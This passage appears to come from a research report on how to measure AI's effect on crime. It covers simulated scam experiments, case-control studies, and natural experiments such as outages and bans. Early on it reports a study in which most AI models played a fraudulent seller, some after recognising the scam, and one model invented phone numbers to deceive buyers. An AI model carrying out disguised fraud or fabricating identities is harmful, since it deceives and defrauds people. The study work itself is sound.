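Simulating the victims avoids these ethical limits. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten AI models run a common marketplace scam, in which a seller offers free garden furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. In each conversation, the same model played both seller and buyer, with the buyer instructed to be credulous, fairly trusting, cautious or guarded. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 (61 percent) ended with the buyer paying in advance.

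That figure does not estimate how many people would pay. Squire points out that when one model plays both parts, the experiment cannot distinguish a skilled seller from a gullible buyer. Strong safety training might make a model both less likely to attempt fraud and less likely to fall for it, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

The instructions also determined much of the result. The cautious buyer would pay if the seller accepted half now and half on delivery, and the seller's instructions included that offer. Excluding conversations in which the seller refused or broke off to warn the buyer, 92 percent of cautious buyers paid, compared with 89 percent of credulous ones. The guarded buyer wanted proof that the seller was a real, traceable person, and only 21 percent paid. Some models made up a name and telephone number. One of them, Kimi, gave an invented number to 16 guarded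 buyers, all of whom paid.

Simulated buyers can also make mistakes that people would not. When the model Muse played the seller, it often stopped selling and warned the buyer about the scam. In several conversations, the buyer, also played by Muse, mistook the warning for the kind of instruction that hackers hide in text to manipulate AI. In one of these, the seller then returned to the scam and the buyer paid.

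The sellers' results are more informative. Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation, but Grok always refused. In 133 of the conversations that ended in payment, the seller had recognised the situation as a possible scam. The word "scam" never appeared in the instructions, so this measures whether models will carry out a thinly disguised fraud, not whether they will help someone who admits to one.

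Running both sides of all 1,200 simulated conversations cost about \$18, or 1.5 cents each. A human scammer who earned \$5 an hour and completed ten such conversations in that time would cost 50 cents per conversation. AI could therefore make many more attempts affordable, even if it were no more persuasive than a person. The simulation leaves out the accounts, listings and payment channels that a real scam needs, and these may limit the number of attempts more than labour does.

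Squire suggests that future tests use one fixed model as the buyer, so that differences between sellers are easier to interpret. Researchers could then have human volunteers play the buyer with money the study provides, and check whether the sellers that do best against the model also do best against people. If they do, researchers could use simulations to track new models cheaply between human trials.

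None of these studies measures how much a victim loses when a fraud succeeds. The delivery fee in the simulation was fixed at \$70, and a phishing study ends when the target clicks the link. Researchers can learn only from real cases whether AI helps a fraudster persuade a frightened victim to make a second and third payment.

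## Comparing offenders with similar people who did not offend

Suppose police examine the phones of several hundred violent offenders and find that 40 percent had used AI before the crime. That figure means little unless we also know what share of similar people who committed no crime had used AI. If that share is also 40 percent, the offenders were no more likely to have used AI than the non-offenders.

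In a case-control study, investigators start with people who have committed the offence (the cases), find similar people who have not (the controls), and check how many in each group had used AI beforehand. Epidemiologists use this design for rare diseases because they don't have to follow millions of people until a few fall ill. It has the same advantage for studying serious violence, which is also rare.

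### The odds ratio and the attributable fraction

In an invented study, investigators compare 400 offenders with 400 controls.

| | Offenders | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Had used AI | 160 (40%) | 120 (30%) |
| Had not used AI | 240 (60%) | 280 (70%) |

The odds ratio divides the offenders' odds of having used AI (160 to 240) by the controls' odds (120 to 280):

odds ratio = (160 × 280) ÷ (240 × 120) = 1.56

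The study cannot estimate the chance that an AI user will offend, because the investigators chose the number of controls. That choice does not affect the odds ratio, since doubling the number of controls would double both control counts, 120 and 280. For a rare offence, the odds ratio also nearly equals the risk of offending among AI users divided by the risk among non-users.

The attributable fraction is the share of offences that would not have happened without the exposure, here the use of AI:

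attributable fraction = share of offenders who used AI × (odds ratio − 1) ÷ odds ratio

With these numbers, the attributable fraction is 0.40 × 0.56 ÷ 1.56, or about 14 percent. The controls include 120 AI users for every 280 non-users. If AI made no difference, the offenders would have the same ratio, with about 103 users to the 240 non-users. There are actually 160 users, and the extra 57 are 14 percent of all 400 offenders. If 40 percent of both groups had used AI, the odds ratio would be 1 and the attributable fraction would be zero.

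The 95 percent interval around the 14 percent estimate is about 5 to 23 percent, counting only sampling error. A study needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 40 and 30 percent.

This calculation counts offenders, not crimes. In the invented country, 600 of the 1,100 grandparent fraudsters use AI. If half of comparable people do, the odds ratio is 1.2 and the attributable fraction is 9 percent, which matches the 100 fraudsters whom AI added. But AI accounts for 24 percent of the successful frauds, because it also lets established fraudsters make more calls. The design is better suited to crimes that most offenders commit only once, such as terrorist attacks.

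### Why motivation breaks the calculation

The 14 percent is a causal effect only under four assumptions:

- The offenders used AI before the crime. Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026) describes a Missouri student who consulted ChatGPT after damaging 17 vehicles. Those chats could not have caused the damage.
- The controls used AI as often as the offenders would have if it had no effect on offending.
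- The investigators measured AI use in the same way in both groups.
- Using AI did not change an offender's chance of getting caught.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet, because people who badly want to commit a crime also look harder for help. In the next table, 45 percent of highly motivated people use AI, compared with 25 percent of everyone else, and AI has no effect on whether anyone offends.

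| | Offenders | Offenders who used AI | Controls | Controls who used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly motivated | 300 | 135 (45%) | 100 | 45 (45%) |
| Less motivated | 100 | 25 (25%) | 300 | 75 (25%) |
| Total | 400 | 160 (40%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 14 percent, although the true figure is zero. An investigator who could measure motivation would compare only equally motivated people and find no difference. In practice nobody can measure motivation well. In terrorism, the two groups also differ far more than in this table, since nearly all attackers are highly motivated and hardly anyone else is.

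It also matters whether offenders used AI before or after deciding to commit the crime. If someone decides to carry out an attack and then asks a chatbot for advice, the chatbot did not cause the decision, though it may have made the attack more likely to succeed. A study of whether AI leads people to offend should therefore count only AI use before the decision, while a study of whether AI makes offenders more effective can also count later use.

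### Precedents from terrorists' use of the internet

Researchers had the same problem with the internet. In *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers*, Gill, Corner and colleagues (2017) used court documents and news reports to study 223 people who were convicted of terrorism in the United Kingdom or died carrying out an attack there between 1990 and 2014. They found online activity related to radicalisation or planning in 61 percent of cases. Of the offenders, 54 percent had learned online about some aspect of what they intended to do, 32 percent had used online resources to prepare for an attack, and one in ten had used them to get past a specific obstacle.

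From 2012, the share of offenders who learned online rose to 76 percent, but the yearly number of offenders did not rise substantially. We would expect this pattern if terrorists simply went online along with everyone else. Stenersen (2008) had already remarked in *The Internet* that many findings about militants online "reflect how people generally use the Internet".

Gill and colleagues had no comparison group of non-offenders, so their odds ratios compare some terrorists with others. Among those who plotted attacks, the odds of having learned online were 3.34 times as high for people who chose homemade bombs, and 4.50 times as high for people who targeted the government rather than civilians. The paper describes the second result as "4.50 times more likely", which overstates the difference. Of those who targeted the government, 83 percent had learned online, and the odds ratio implies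 that about 52 percent of the others had, so those who targeted the government were 1.6 times as likely to have done so. The most likely reason for both differences is that harder attacks require more research, which again means the plan led to the internet use.

The data have two further weaknesses that would also affect a study of AI. Journalists seldom report what an offender did not do, so the researchers coded missing information as "no". The researchers also often could not tell the order of events.

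Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *The Base Rate Study*, supplied the missing comparison for a different sample. They compared 125 lone-actor terrorists from the United States, Europe and Australia with 2,108 members of an online survey panel. A third of the panel answered the sensitive questions directly. Of these 706 people, 19.6 percent had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda, 10.9 percent had interacted with extremists online, and 7.1 percent had searched for extremist material. (A list experiment with the rest of the panel gave impossible negative estimates for most of these questions.)

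The terrorists had higher rates on most such measures, but no single factor separated the two groups. At a rate of 7.1 percent, 710,000 people in a country of 10 million adults would have searched for extremist material, and nearly all of them would be harmless.

Clemmow and colleagues measured recent stressful experiences differently in the two groups. Members of the public answered a questionnaire, while the terrorists' experiences came from public sources such as news reports, which rarely mention minor stresses such as a broken promise. The public reported an average of 5.3 stressful experiences, compared with 3.2 found for the terrorists. Because of the different methods, this gap is not good evidence that stress protects people from becoming terrorists. The public panel was also not representative of the population.

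Combining the two studies would be a mistake. Comparing the 54 percent of terrorists who learned online with the 7.1 percent of the public who searched for extremist material would give an odds ratio of about 15 and an attributable fraction of about 50 percent. But hardly anyone researches an attack without some interest in carrying one out, so the comparison would mostly measure the wish to attack.

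### Whether instructions are enough

Even offenders who obtained instructions may not have benefited from them. *Beyond the Internet* (Kenney, 2010) distinguishes *techne*, abstract knowledge that a manual can pass on, from *mētis*, practical skill that comes from experience. Kenney argues that attackers need both and that the internet is a poor source of *mētis*. The internet was not always a good source of *techne* either. Kenney said at a symposium that year that many online recipes contained "glaring errors" (Capital News Service, *Terrorists find wealth of information on the web*, 2010).

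Other studies examine teaching rather than texts. Stenersen (2013), in *'Bomb-Making for Beginners'*, studied online courses in which jihadists tried to teach one another, and found few active participants but wide interest. *Improved terrorist practical learning potentials from internet-based platforms* argues that training material has since improved as a teaching tool, which helps lone actors in particular, but that jihadists have not made full use of interactive instruction. A chatbot could provide such instruction, because it can answer follow-up questions at any hour without a human trainer.

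Recent interviews give some support to both sides. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports on a Cambridge study in which former fighters of the Nigerian group said AI had helped with weapons, planning and propaganda. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes one episode in which a faction used AI to learn how to jump trenches on motorcycles. Eighteen fighters died in training, so the advice evidently did not replace practice, but eight learned to make the jump. The study had no comparison group, so the interviews cannot show whether the fighters would have managed without AI.

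### Choosing the controls

Since motivation is the main problem, the best controls are people who wanted to do the same thing. Investigators could compare the AI use of people who carried out an attack with that of controls who planned one but gave up. *Violent and Nonviolent Terrorist Suspects* comes close to this design. It compared 57 violent with 292 nonviolent suspects in the Netherlands, using official registers covering the two years before they became suspects, and found more similarities than differences.

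Researchers can also compare people who used AI to plan an attack with people who planned the same kind of attack without it. This can show whether the AI users succeeded more often or did more harm, but not whether AI led more people to plan attacks, because everyone in the study had already planned one. Any difference in outcomes may also have causes other than AI, since the AI users may have been more determined, or may have turned to AI because they lacked skilled friends.

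Other kinds of offenders are easier to find for comparison. In *From Crime to Terrorism*, Rodermond and Thijs compared Dutch terrorist suspects with both ordinary criminal suspects and the general population. In *Risk factors for terrorism*, Dhumad and colleagues compared 160 people convicted of terrorism with 65 convicted murderers and 88 other controls. The terrorists were more likely than the other controls to have been persistently disobedient as children, but less likely than the murderers to have an antisocial personality disorder, so the choice of controls affects which traits stand out.

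Other offenders are risky controls in a study of AI's effect on crime because they may use AI for their own crimes. If 40 percent of terrorists and 55 percent of fraudsters in a hypothetical country use AI, comparing the two groups gives an odds ratio of 0.55, which would make AI appear to prevent terrorism.

Controls drawn from the whole population avoid this problem but rarely share the offenders' motives. They should at least match the offenders in age, sex and country, and investigators should measure AI use at the same date for both groups, because it has grown so fast. An AI company's customers are unsuitable as controls because they all use AI. If investigators count only people who asked a chatbot about attacks as users, almost no controls will qualify and the odds ratio will be enormous. A definition that covers any use of AI will include people who only wanted help with an essay.

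An investigator can use several control groups at once. If the odds ratio is about 1.5 with ordinary people as the controls and falls to 1 with people who planned an attack and gave up, motivation probably explains the difference.

### Chat logs and the offenders who get caught

Chat logs from seized devices are far better evidence than news reports. They are usually dated and include both the question and the answer, so investigators can check whether the offender learned anything useful before the crime. But police do not seize the phones of controls, so researchers have to measure controls' AI use in another way, such as a survey. Suppose 40 percent of both groups used AI. Police find every case among the offenders, but a quarter of the controls who used AI forget or deny it in the survey. The measured rates are then 40 and 30 percent, and the formula gives an attributable fraction of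 14 percent when the true value is zero.

Volunteers could donate their chat histories, though people with something to hide would probably refuse. Investigators could also use chat histories from devices that police searched before clearing the suspects, if the law and strict privacy rules allow it.

AI use can also be the reason an offender gets caught. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* (2026) describes a man who received eight years' probation after OpenAI reported his conversations about threats against a former girlfriend to the FBI. Someone who had made the same plans in a paper notebook might never have entered the data. The size of the bias is easy to calculate:

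measured odds ratio = true odds ratio × (chance of catching an offender who used AI ÷ chance of catching one who did not)

If AI has no effect on offending but makes an offender 1.56 times as likely to get caught, the odds ratio will again be 1.56. If AI helps offenders escape, the odds ratio will be too low. The bias should be small for completed mass-casualty attacks, because police identify most attackers. It is much larger for foiled plots, because police discover some of them through the chats, so researchers should analyse completed attacks and foiled plots separately.

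### What the court cases of 2025 and 2026 can support

Chatbot conversations now appear in court more often, according to IBTimes UK's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Are Increasingly Turning Up as Evidence* (2026). Some of that increase must come from growth in ordinary AI use, and some may come from police learning to ask for the logs.

*Tell me how to make a bomb* (International Centre for Counter-Terrorism [ICCT], 2026) identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a group linked to a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025 had used ChatGPT for research beforehand. These cases show that people planning attacks consult chatbots, but they cannot be used to calculate an odds ratio because the researchers selected them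 for their use of AI. To calculate one, the ICCT would also need every plot from the same period that did not involve AI, and a control group.

Some of the evidence is also untested. *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports a police allegation that a chatbot wrote code and coached the suspect. A conviction establishes only that the defendant committed the crime, and courts seldom need to decide whether it would have happened without the chatbot. Prosecutors may use chats to prove intent, and a defendant may have reason to exaggerate the chatbot's influence.

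*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026) describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who was arrested at Windsor Castle carrying a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. Chail and his chatbot "girlfriend" had discussed a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. The record of their conversations doesn't show what Chail would have done without them. The article finds little evidence so far that generative AI makes terrorists significantly more capable, as opposed to more efficient.

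When a case file is detailed enough, investigators can check whether the offender had been stuck on a problem, whether other sources had failed, whether the chatbot's answer was correct and new to the offender, and whether the offender acted on it. A case that meets all four conditions is fairly strong evidence that AI helped. It is weaker evidence that the attack depended on AI, because the offender might have chosen a simpler method without it. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) notes that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and that attackers often prefer such methods because they are dependable.

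For terrorism, the small number of attackers limits what this design can detect, even when the files are excellent. If 30 percent of controls use AI, a study of 50 attackers could reliably detect a difference only if about 49 percent of the attackers used it, however many controls the study had. That is an attributable fraction of 27 percent. Pooling data from several countries would add cases, but AI use and police practice differ between countries, so each attacker would need controls from the same country.

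Complete case files can still put an upper limit on the attributable fraction without any controls, because that fraction cannot exceed the share of offenders who used AI. If investigators examined all 100 attacks in a region and found earlier AI use in 12, at most 12 depended on the attacker's own use of it. This limit holds however motivated the attackers were. It does not cover AI that other people used, for instance to write propaganda that recruited an attacker, and it requires investigators to find every relevant chat. If police could not unlock the devices of ten of the other attackers, the limit would rise to 22.

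## Using changes in access to AI that researchers did not cause

Comparisons between offenders and other people are misleading because people who badly want to commit a crime also look harder for help. An outage or a ban avoids much of this problem because it takes AI away from determined and half-hearted offenders alike. Such a change is a natural experiment, meaning that researchers did not arrange it, but it separates people or periods with access from those without almost at random. How much researchers can learn from it depends on why access changed and what else changed at the same time.

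### Cybercrime before and after ChatGPT

The simplest design needs only one series of counts and one date. In an interrupted time series, researchers fit a trend to the weeks before a change and extend it past the change. The extended line is their counterfactual. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, applied this design to the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Their model was:

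reports in week t = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × (0 before the release, 1 after) + β₃ × weeks since the release + error

Here β₁ is the weekly growth before the release, β₂ is the jump at the release, and β₃ is the change in weekly growth afterwards. Luu and Samuel fitted the model to two sets of reports that ran until October 2023, one from AbuseIPDB, where system administrators report internet addresses that attack their networks, and one from Chainabuse, where people report cryptocurrency scams.

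| | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly reports just before the release, according to the fitted trend | about 4.6 million | about 950 |
| Jump at the release | 1.12 million (24%) | 722 (76%) |
| Change in weekly growth afterwards | −16,670 | +10 |

Both jumps are statistically significant, and they remained so in a second model that accounted for correlation between neighbouring weeks and, for the scams, the price of Bitcoin.

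Something probably changed around that date, but ChatGPT is unlikely to have caused such a large and sudden jump. It would have had to raise the number of malicious addresses by about a quarter almost as soon as it came out, yet offenders on criminal forums were still mostly experimenting with AI more than two years later.

Other explanations fit at least as well. The AbuseIPDB data begin in January 2022, so the period before the release contains no December, and the model cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from changes that happen every winter. The count may also rise when more companies connect their security systems to AbuseIPDB. For cryptocurrency scams, another explanation is that the exchange FTX had collapsed less than three weeks before the release, which gave fraudsters many worried customers to target.

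Luu and Samuel advise caution about causality. They note that a control series, one that the release should not have affected, would strengthen the design, but they did not use one. They could also have tested their result by repeating the analysis with false release dates, such as the first day of every month in 2022. If several of those dates produced similar jumps, the jump in November would be weak evidence that the release had an effect.

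A good control series is hard to find, because ChatGPT came out in most of the world on the same day. OpenAI did not offer it in some countries, but cybercriminals attack across borders, so those countries also received attacks from people who had it. An investigator could instead compare an offence that AI helps with more to one that it helps with less. If phishing rose by 30 percent and the theft of card details at cash machines rose by 10 percent, the difference of 20 percentage points might be due to AI. But if some card thieves had switched to phishing because AI made it easier, they would raise one count and lower the other, and the difference would overstate AI's effect on crime as a whole.

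### A propaganda site that switched to AI

Knowing when a particular offender adopted AI is more informative than knowing when AI became generally available. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues found such an adoption date in *Generative propaganda* (2025) for DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Its operators mixed invented stories about Ukrainian corruption with ordinary news to make the site look genuine. One false story, that President Zelensky had bought yachts, reached tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress.

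Until September 2023 the operators copied their ordinary news almost word for word from a few other sites. On 20 September the wording became original. One article from that day included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it, and others contained leftover instructions about political slant. Wack and colleagues collected the 22,889 articles that the site published from April to November and compared the periods before and after the switch.

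Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before the drop as the baseline to avoid overstating the rise. The articles also covered a wider range of topics, and their average score on a standard measure of variety rose from 0.29 to 0.45.

To test whether quality had suffered, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

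This is the closest anyone has come to measuring the effect of AI on a real case of misuse, with a baseline from the same site. The main weakness is that other things changed too. Wack and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out other changes inside the operation, such as new staff or more money. The drop in output over the summer suggests the operators may have been reorganising. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, less than three weeks after the switch, which gave every news site more to report.

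The earlier method also makes the result harder to interpret. Copying an article takes very little work, so faster writing is unlikely to explain why output more than doubled. The AI may have helped mainly by choosing articles and changing their slant, which let the operators draw on Fox News and Russian state media as well as on sites that already shared their views. Or they may have automated publication at the same time with an ordinary script, which would have raised output without any AI.

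If other sites in DC Weekly's network kept their old methods that autumn, their output would show how much of the rise in DC Weekly's output came from the news or from new money. But output is only one step between the tool and the harm. If DC Weekly had the same number of visitors and each still read one article, publishing 2.4 times as many articles would not persuade more people.

### Adding a comparison group

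A difference-in-differences study uses a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the change in access. For example, a regulator might make a company withdraw an AI model in one region while people in a similar region can still use it.

| Fraud reports per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region where the model is withdrawn | 1,000 | 930 | −70 |
| Region where it stays available | 1,000 | 980 | −20 |
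| Difference | | | −50 |

After the withdrawal, weekly reports fell by 70 in the first region. They also fell by 20 in the other region, perhaps because of a national police campaign. The counterfactual for the first region is therefore 980 reports a week, and the estimated effect of the withdrawal is a reduction of 50 reports a week. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the full reduction of 70 to the withdrawal.

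This estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that, without the withdrawal, reports would have changed by the same amount in both regions. The regions can have different levels of fraud, as long as they respond in the same way to everything else that changed.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the withdrawal, but an investigator can check whether the assumption is plausible:

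- Compare the two regions over the previous year or two. If reports in the first region were already falling faster, the gap may have nothing to do with the model.
- Pretend that the withdrawal happened six months earlier and repeat the calculation. The effect should be close to zero.
- Repeat the calculation for an offence that the model cannot help with, such as bicycle theft. An "effect" on stolen bicycles would suggest that police or the public in one region had changed how they record or report crime.
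- Try other comparison regions. An estimate that changes from 50 to 10 when one region replaces another is not reliable.

None of these checks can detect a separate change that happened in one region in the same week as the withdrawal. For example, a regulator worried enough to remove a model may also warn the public about fraud, which could reduce fraud or encourage more victims to report it.

When the regions differ in size, comparing counts and comparing percentages can give different results. Suppose the comparison region had 5,000 reports a week and they fell by 2 percent, to 4,900. Subtracting the changes in counts gives −70 − (−100) = +30, as if the withdrawal had increased fraud. In percentages, the expected fall in the first region is again 2 percent, or 20 reports, and the estimated effect is still 50 fewer reports. Percentages are usually more sensible for crime counts, but the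 investigator should choose between the two before seeing the result.

Even if trends are parallel and reports are independent, reliably detecting an effect of 50 reports takes about 12 weeks of data before the withdrawal and 12 after it. With only one week on each side, chance alone typically moves the estimate by about 63 reports, which is more than the effect itself.

### When cables and outages decide who has access

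Access often changes for reasons that have nothing to do with crime. Economists call such a reason an instrument if it affects crime only by changing access. Suppose a shortage of money delays broadband in half of a country's towns. In the towns that got it early, 60 percent of people use the internet and police record 33 sex crimes per 100,000 people. In the others, the figures are 40 percent and 30 crimes. The effect of internet use is then:

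effect per percentage point of use = difference in crime ÷ difference in use = (33 − 30) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.15 crimes per 100,000

Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues (2012), in *Broadband Internet*, used this approach in Norway, where a public programme with limited funds gradually extended broadband from 2000 to 2008. They found that internet use substantially increased reports, charges and convictions for rape and other sex crimes. They considered three explanations: victims may have become more willing to report, offenders may have found victims more easily, or internet use, possibly of pornography, may have made people more likely to offend. They found no sign in their data that the increase came from victims' greater willingness to report.

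In an early draft, the estimated effect of each percentage point of internet use was 0.14 additional rapes and 0.16 additional cases of child sexual abuse per 100,000 people. A commentator on Good Authority multiplied these figures by 50, roughly the percentage-point rise in Norwegian internet use. If the estimates held over that range, the internet would account for about half of all rapes and a third of child sexual abuse. The commentator wanted to see a plain graph of the raw data before judging such a large effect.

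A similar study in Germany found the opposite. Nolte (2017), in *The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder*, used the telephone network that West Germany laid out in the 1960s. The distance from a home to the nearest distribution point hardly affected phone calls, but lines longer than 4,200 metres could not carry broadband. In the three federal states with data on child sexual abuse, each additional percentage point of broadband coverage reduced recorded cases by 0.059 per 10,000 people. Coverage had no effect on rape. According to Nolte, the published version of the Norwegian study found an effect on rape but not on child abuse.

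Nolte's estimate also becomes implausible when extended to the average coverage of 84 percent. It implies that broadband prevented about five cases per 10,000 people, but police recorded only about one case per 10,000 both before and after it arrived. Without broadband, the rate would have had to rise about sixfold. An instrument measures the effect only for the people whose access it changed, here those near the 4,200-metre limit, and the effect may be quite different elsewhere. For AI, an instrument such as a blocked website would measure the effect on offenders who give up when access becomes inconvenient, but would provide little evidence about those determined enough to get around the block.

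Outages cut access suddenly and briefly. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) used them to study 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in Germany from January 2015 to early 2017. The study counted weekly posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD, and estimated how many people in each of 4,466 municipalities were active on that page. In weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in municipalities where more people were active on the page.

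That pattern could arise simply because hostile places have both more AfD users and more attacks whenever refugees are in the news. Müller and Schwarz therefore examined 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe internet outage in a given week. During the outages, attacks were about 70 percent below average, and the link between Facebook posts and attacks disappeared. They also placed 313 imaginary outages at random, 500 times. The real outages produced a stronger result than 97 percent of the imaginary sets.

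However, attacks were so rare that 313 average municipality-weeks would have contained only about two. Even if outages had no effect, the chance of seeing no attacks would be about one in eight. A broader definition, with more than 1,200 outages, gave similar results, but only about eight attacks would normally have occurred during those outages. The study is better evidence that social media contributed to the violence than of how much it contributed.

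Müller and Schwarz also used eight outages of Facebook itself, which affected all of Germany at once. The outages disrupted municipalities with many Facebook users more than those with few, so the researchers could still compare the two. Investigators could study an outage of a popular chatbot in the same way if they knew which groups of offenders relied on it most.

### How fast attack-for-hire sites came back

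What offenders do after police close a criminal service overnight is probably the best available guide to what they would do if they lost an AI model. Attack-for-hire sites, for example, let customers pay a few dollars a month to flood a website or a rival gamer's connection with traffic until it fails (a DDoS attack). Like chatbots, these sites let people without technical skill do something that used to require it.

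In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 websites that sold distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) identified 58 such sites under three common domain endings, so customers still had many alternatives. Collier and colleagues (2019) found that the number of attacks fell significantly, but only for a few weeks.

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied a larger operation with two waves of seizures. They combined four sources of attack data with records of visits to the seized sites, whose addresses led to a page the researchers ran.

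| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11 |
| Services that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time until they returned | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | 20–40% fewer | minimal |

The services that returned under new addresses attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than before. Yet attacks worldwide fell by at most 40 percent, for no more than about six weeks. Attacks fell less than visits partly because many attacks never came from the seized sites, but also because customers moved elsewhere. About a quarter of the internet addresses from which people visited a seized site also appeared at another one. An AI company that bans fraudsters can similarly see the drop in its own users, but not how much fraud those people still commit with other tools.

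A cheaper measure seems to have worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for these services that such attacks are illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and its effect disappeared soon after it ended. Attacks on other countries provide a comparison that a before-and-after study lacks. However, if some attackers switched from British to foreign targets, the comparison overstates the benefit.

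### Bans, outages and withdrawals of AI

Italy's data protection authority objected to OpenAI's handling of personal data in 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there from the end of March until 28 April. The block is a promising natural experiment because the regulator acted over privacy, not because fraud was rising, and because ChatGPT had few good rivals at the time. Researchers could compare fraud reports in Italy with those in similar countries and check whether any gap opened in April and closed in May.

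But the ban applied to people in Italy, and many of those who defraud Italians work from abroad, so an investigator would need to focus on frauds committed from within the country. The ban also lasted only four weeks. With the weekly numbers of the invented regions and a year of earlier data, an investigator could reliably detect an effect only if it were at least about 64 reports a week. The true effect was probably much smaller, because few offenders can have depended on ChatGPT four months after its release.

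Some Italian users could also have evaded the block with a VPN, which can make a computer appear to be in another country. Vu and colleagues found that only about 2 percent of visits to the seized attack-for-hire sites came through VPNs or other public proxies. That suggests many low-skilled offenders don't normally hide their location, but visitors to those sites had less reason to hide it than someone facing a national block.

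Regional restrictions that last for months would give any effect on crime time to appear. When a company launches a model in some countries well before others, investigators can compare the two groups twice, once while only the first group has the model and again after the second group gets it. If the model increases fraud, a gap in fraud should open between the groups after the first launch and narrow after the second. However, companies choose where to launch, and they may start in rich countries where online fraud is already growing faster.

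Service outages, by contrast, happen without warning, usually for technical reasons, but most last only hours. Police statistics can't measure effects over such short periods, because victims may take weeks to report a fraud, but email providers and phone companies can count attempts by the hour. Suppose a provider normally blocks a million scam emails in six hours. During a six-hour chatbot outage it blocks 960,000, and in the next six hours 1,030,000. Offenders postponed 30,000 of the missing 40,000 emails, so the outage prevented only 10,000. An investigator who stopped counting when the service came back would overestimate the lasting effect fourfold.

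The most recent opportunity is the withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw them on 12 June 2026, and that they returned on 1 July. Any effect of the withdrawal on crime should appear after the first date and fade after the second, a pattern that few unrelated trends would share.

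The effect would still be very hard to detect in crime reports. In the invented country, losing the most popular voice-cloning model reduces fraud losses by 3.6 percent. If the number of frauds fell by the same share, an investigator would need about 12,000 frauds in each period to detect that drop, but 19 days contain about 137. Access to a competing model may also have changed around the same time, since Lawfare reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

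The withdrawal is more useful for studying where misusers went. Anthropic could check how many of the accounts it suspected of fraud switched to its older models, and other companies could look for a rise in suspicious new accounts from 12 June. Even a rough estimate of how many misusers switched would help interpret later bans.

### What offenders do instead

When one AI model becomes unavailable but its rivals remain, people can switch to a rival. A natural experiment based on that change can still be valid, but it measures the effect on crime of having that model in addition to the others, not the effect of AI as a whole.

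In the invented country, the loss of the most popular voice-cloning model cuts fraud losses by \$0.52 million, while the loss of all generative AI cuts them by \$6.52 million. If offenders who do not switch lose the whole benefit of AI, the two effects are related as follows:

effect of losing one model = effect of losing all AI × (1 − share who switch × share of the benefit they keep)

If 96 percent of offenders switch and keep 96 percent of the benefit, the loss of one model removes only 8 percent of the full effect. In principle, an investigator could estimate the full effect by dividing \$0.52 million by 0.08, which gives about \$6.5 million. But if offenders kept 99 percent of the benefit, the divisor would be 0.05 and the estimate would be more than \$10 million. Nobody knows these shares precisely enough for the result to be useful.

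Nobody can carry out the larger experiment either, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, and a company cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. Hughes and colleagues found that offenders who use AI mostly choose mainstream products over tools made for crime. Withdrawing a mainstream model would therefore inconvenience many of them at first, but they could switch to another mainstream model or an open-weight one. Some might end up with a model that has no safeguards and no company watching for misuse. The withdrawal could then increase crime, even as the original company recorded less of it.

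The measured effect also depends on when the investigator looks. Half of the attack-for-hire services that returned after the first seizures were back within 19 hours, and attacks had recovered within about six weeks. A study of the first week after a withdrawal measures the disruption before offenders adapt. A regulator considering a permanent ban needs to know what effect remains over the following year, after they have adapted, but most outages and bans are too short to show this.

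Offenders who switch targets can also spoil the comparison group. Suppose that without the withdrawal, reports in all the invented regions would have fallen from 1,000 to 960 a week. The withdrawal removes 30 frauds a week from the first region, which leaves 930, but the offenders commit 20 of those frauds in the comparison region instead, which raises its count to 980. These are the same numbers as before, so the calculation again gives an effect of 50, although the withdrawal reduced total fraud by only 10 a week. To detect this, an investigator can add a third region too far away, or with too different a language, for the offenders to work in. Reports there would have fallen to 960, which would show that the first comparison region was receiving extra fraud.

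Finally, withdrawing a model does not undo all its effects. Fraudsters keep the scripts it wrote, the voices they cloned and the skills they learned from it. People whom AI drew into fraud may continue without it. Losses might therefore hardly fall after a withdrawal, even if the model's release had greatly increased them.

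## Randomising protection instead of harm

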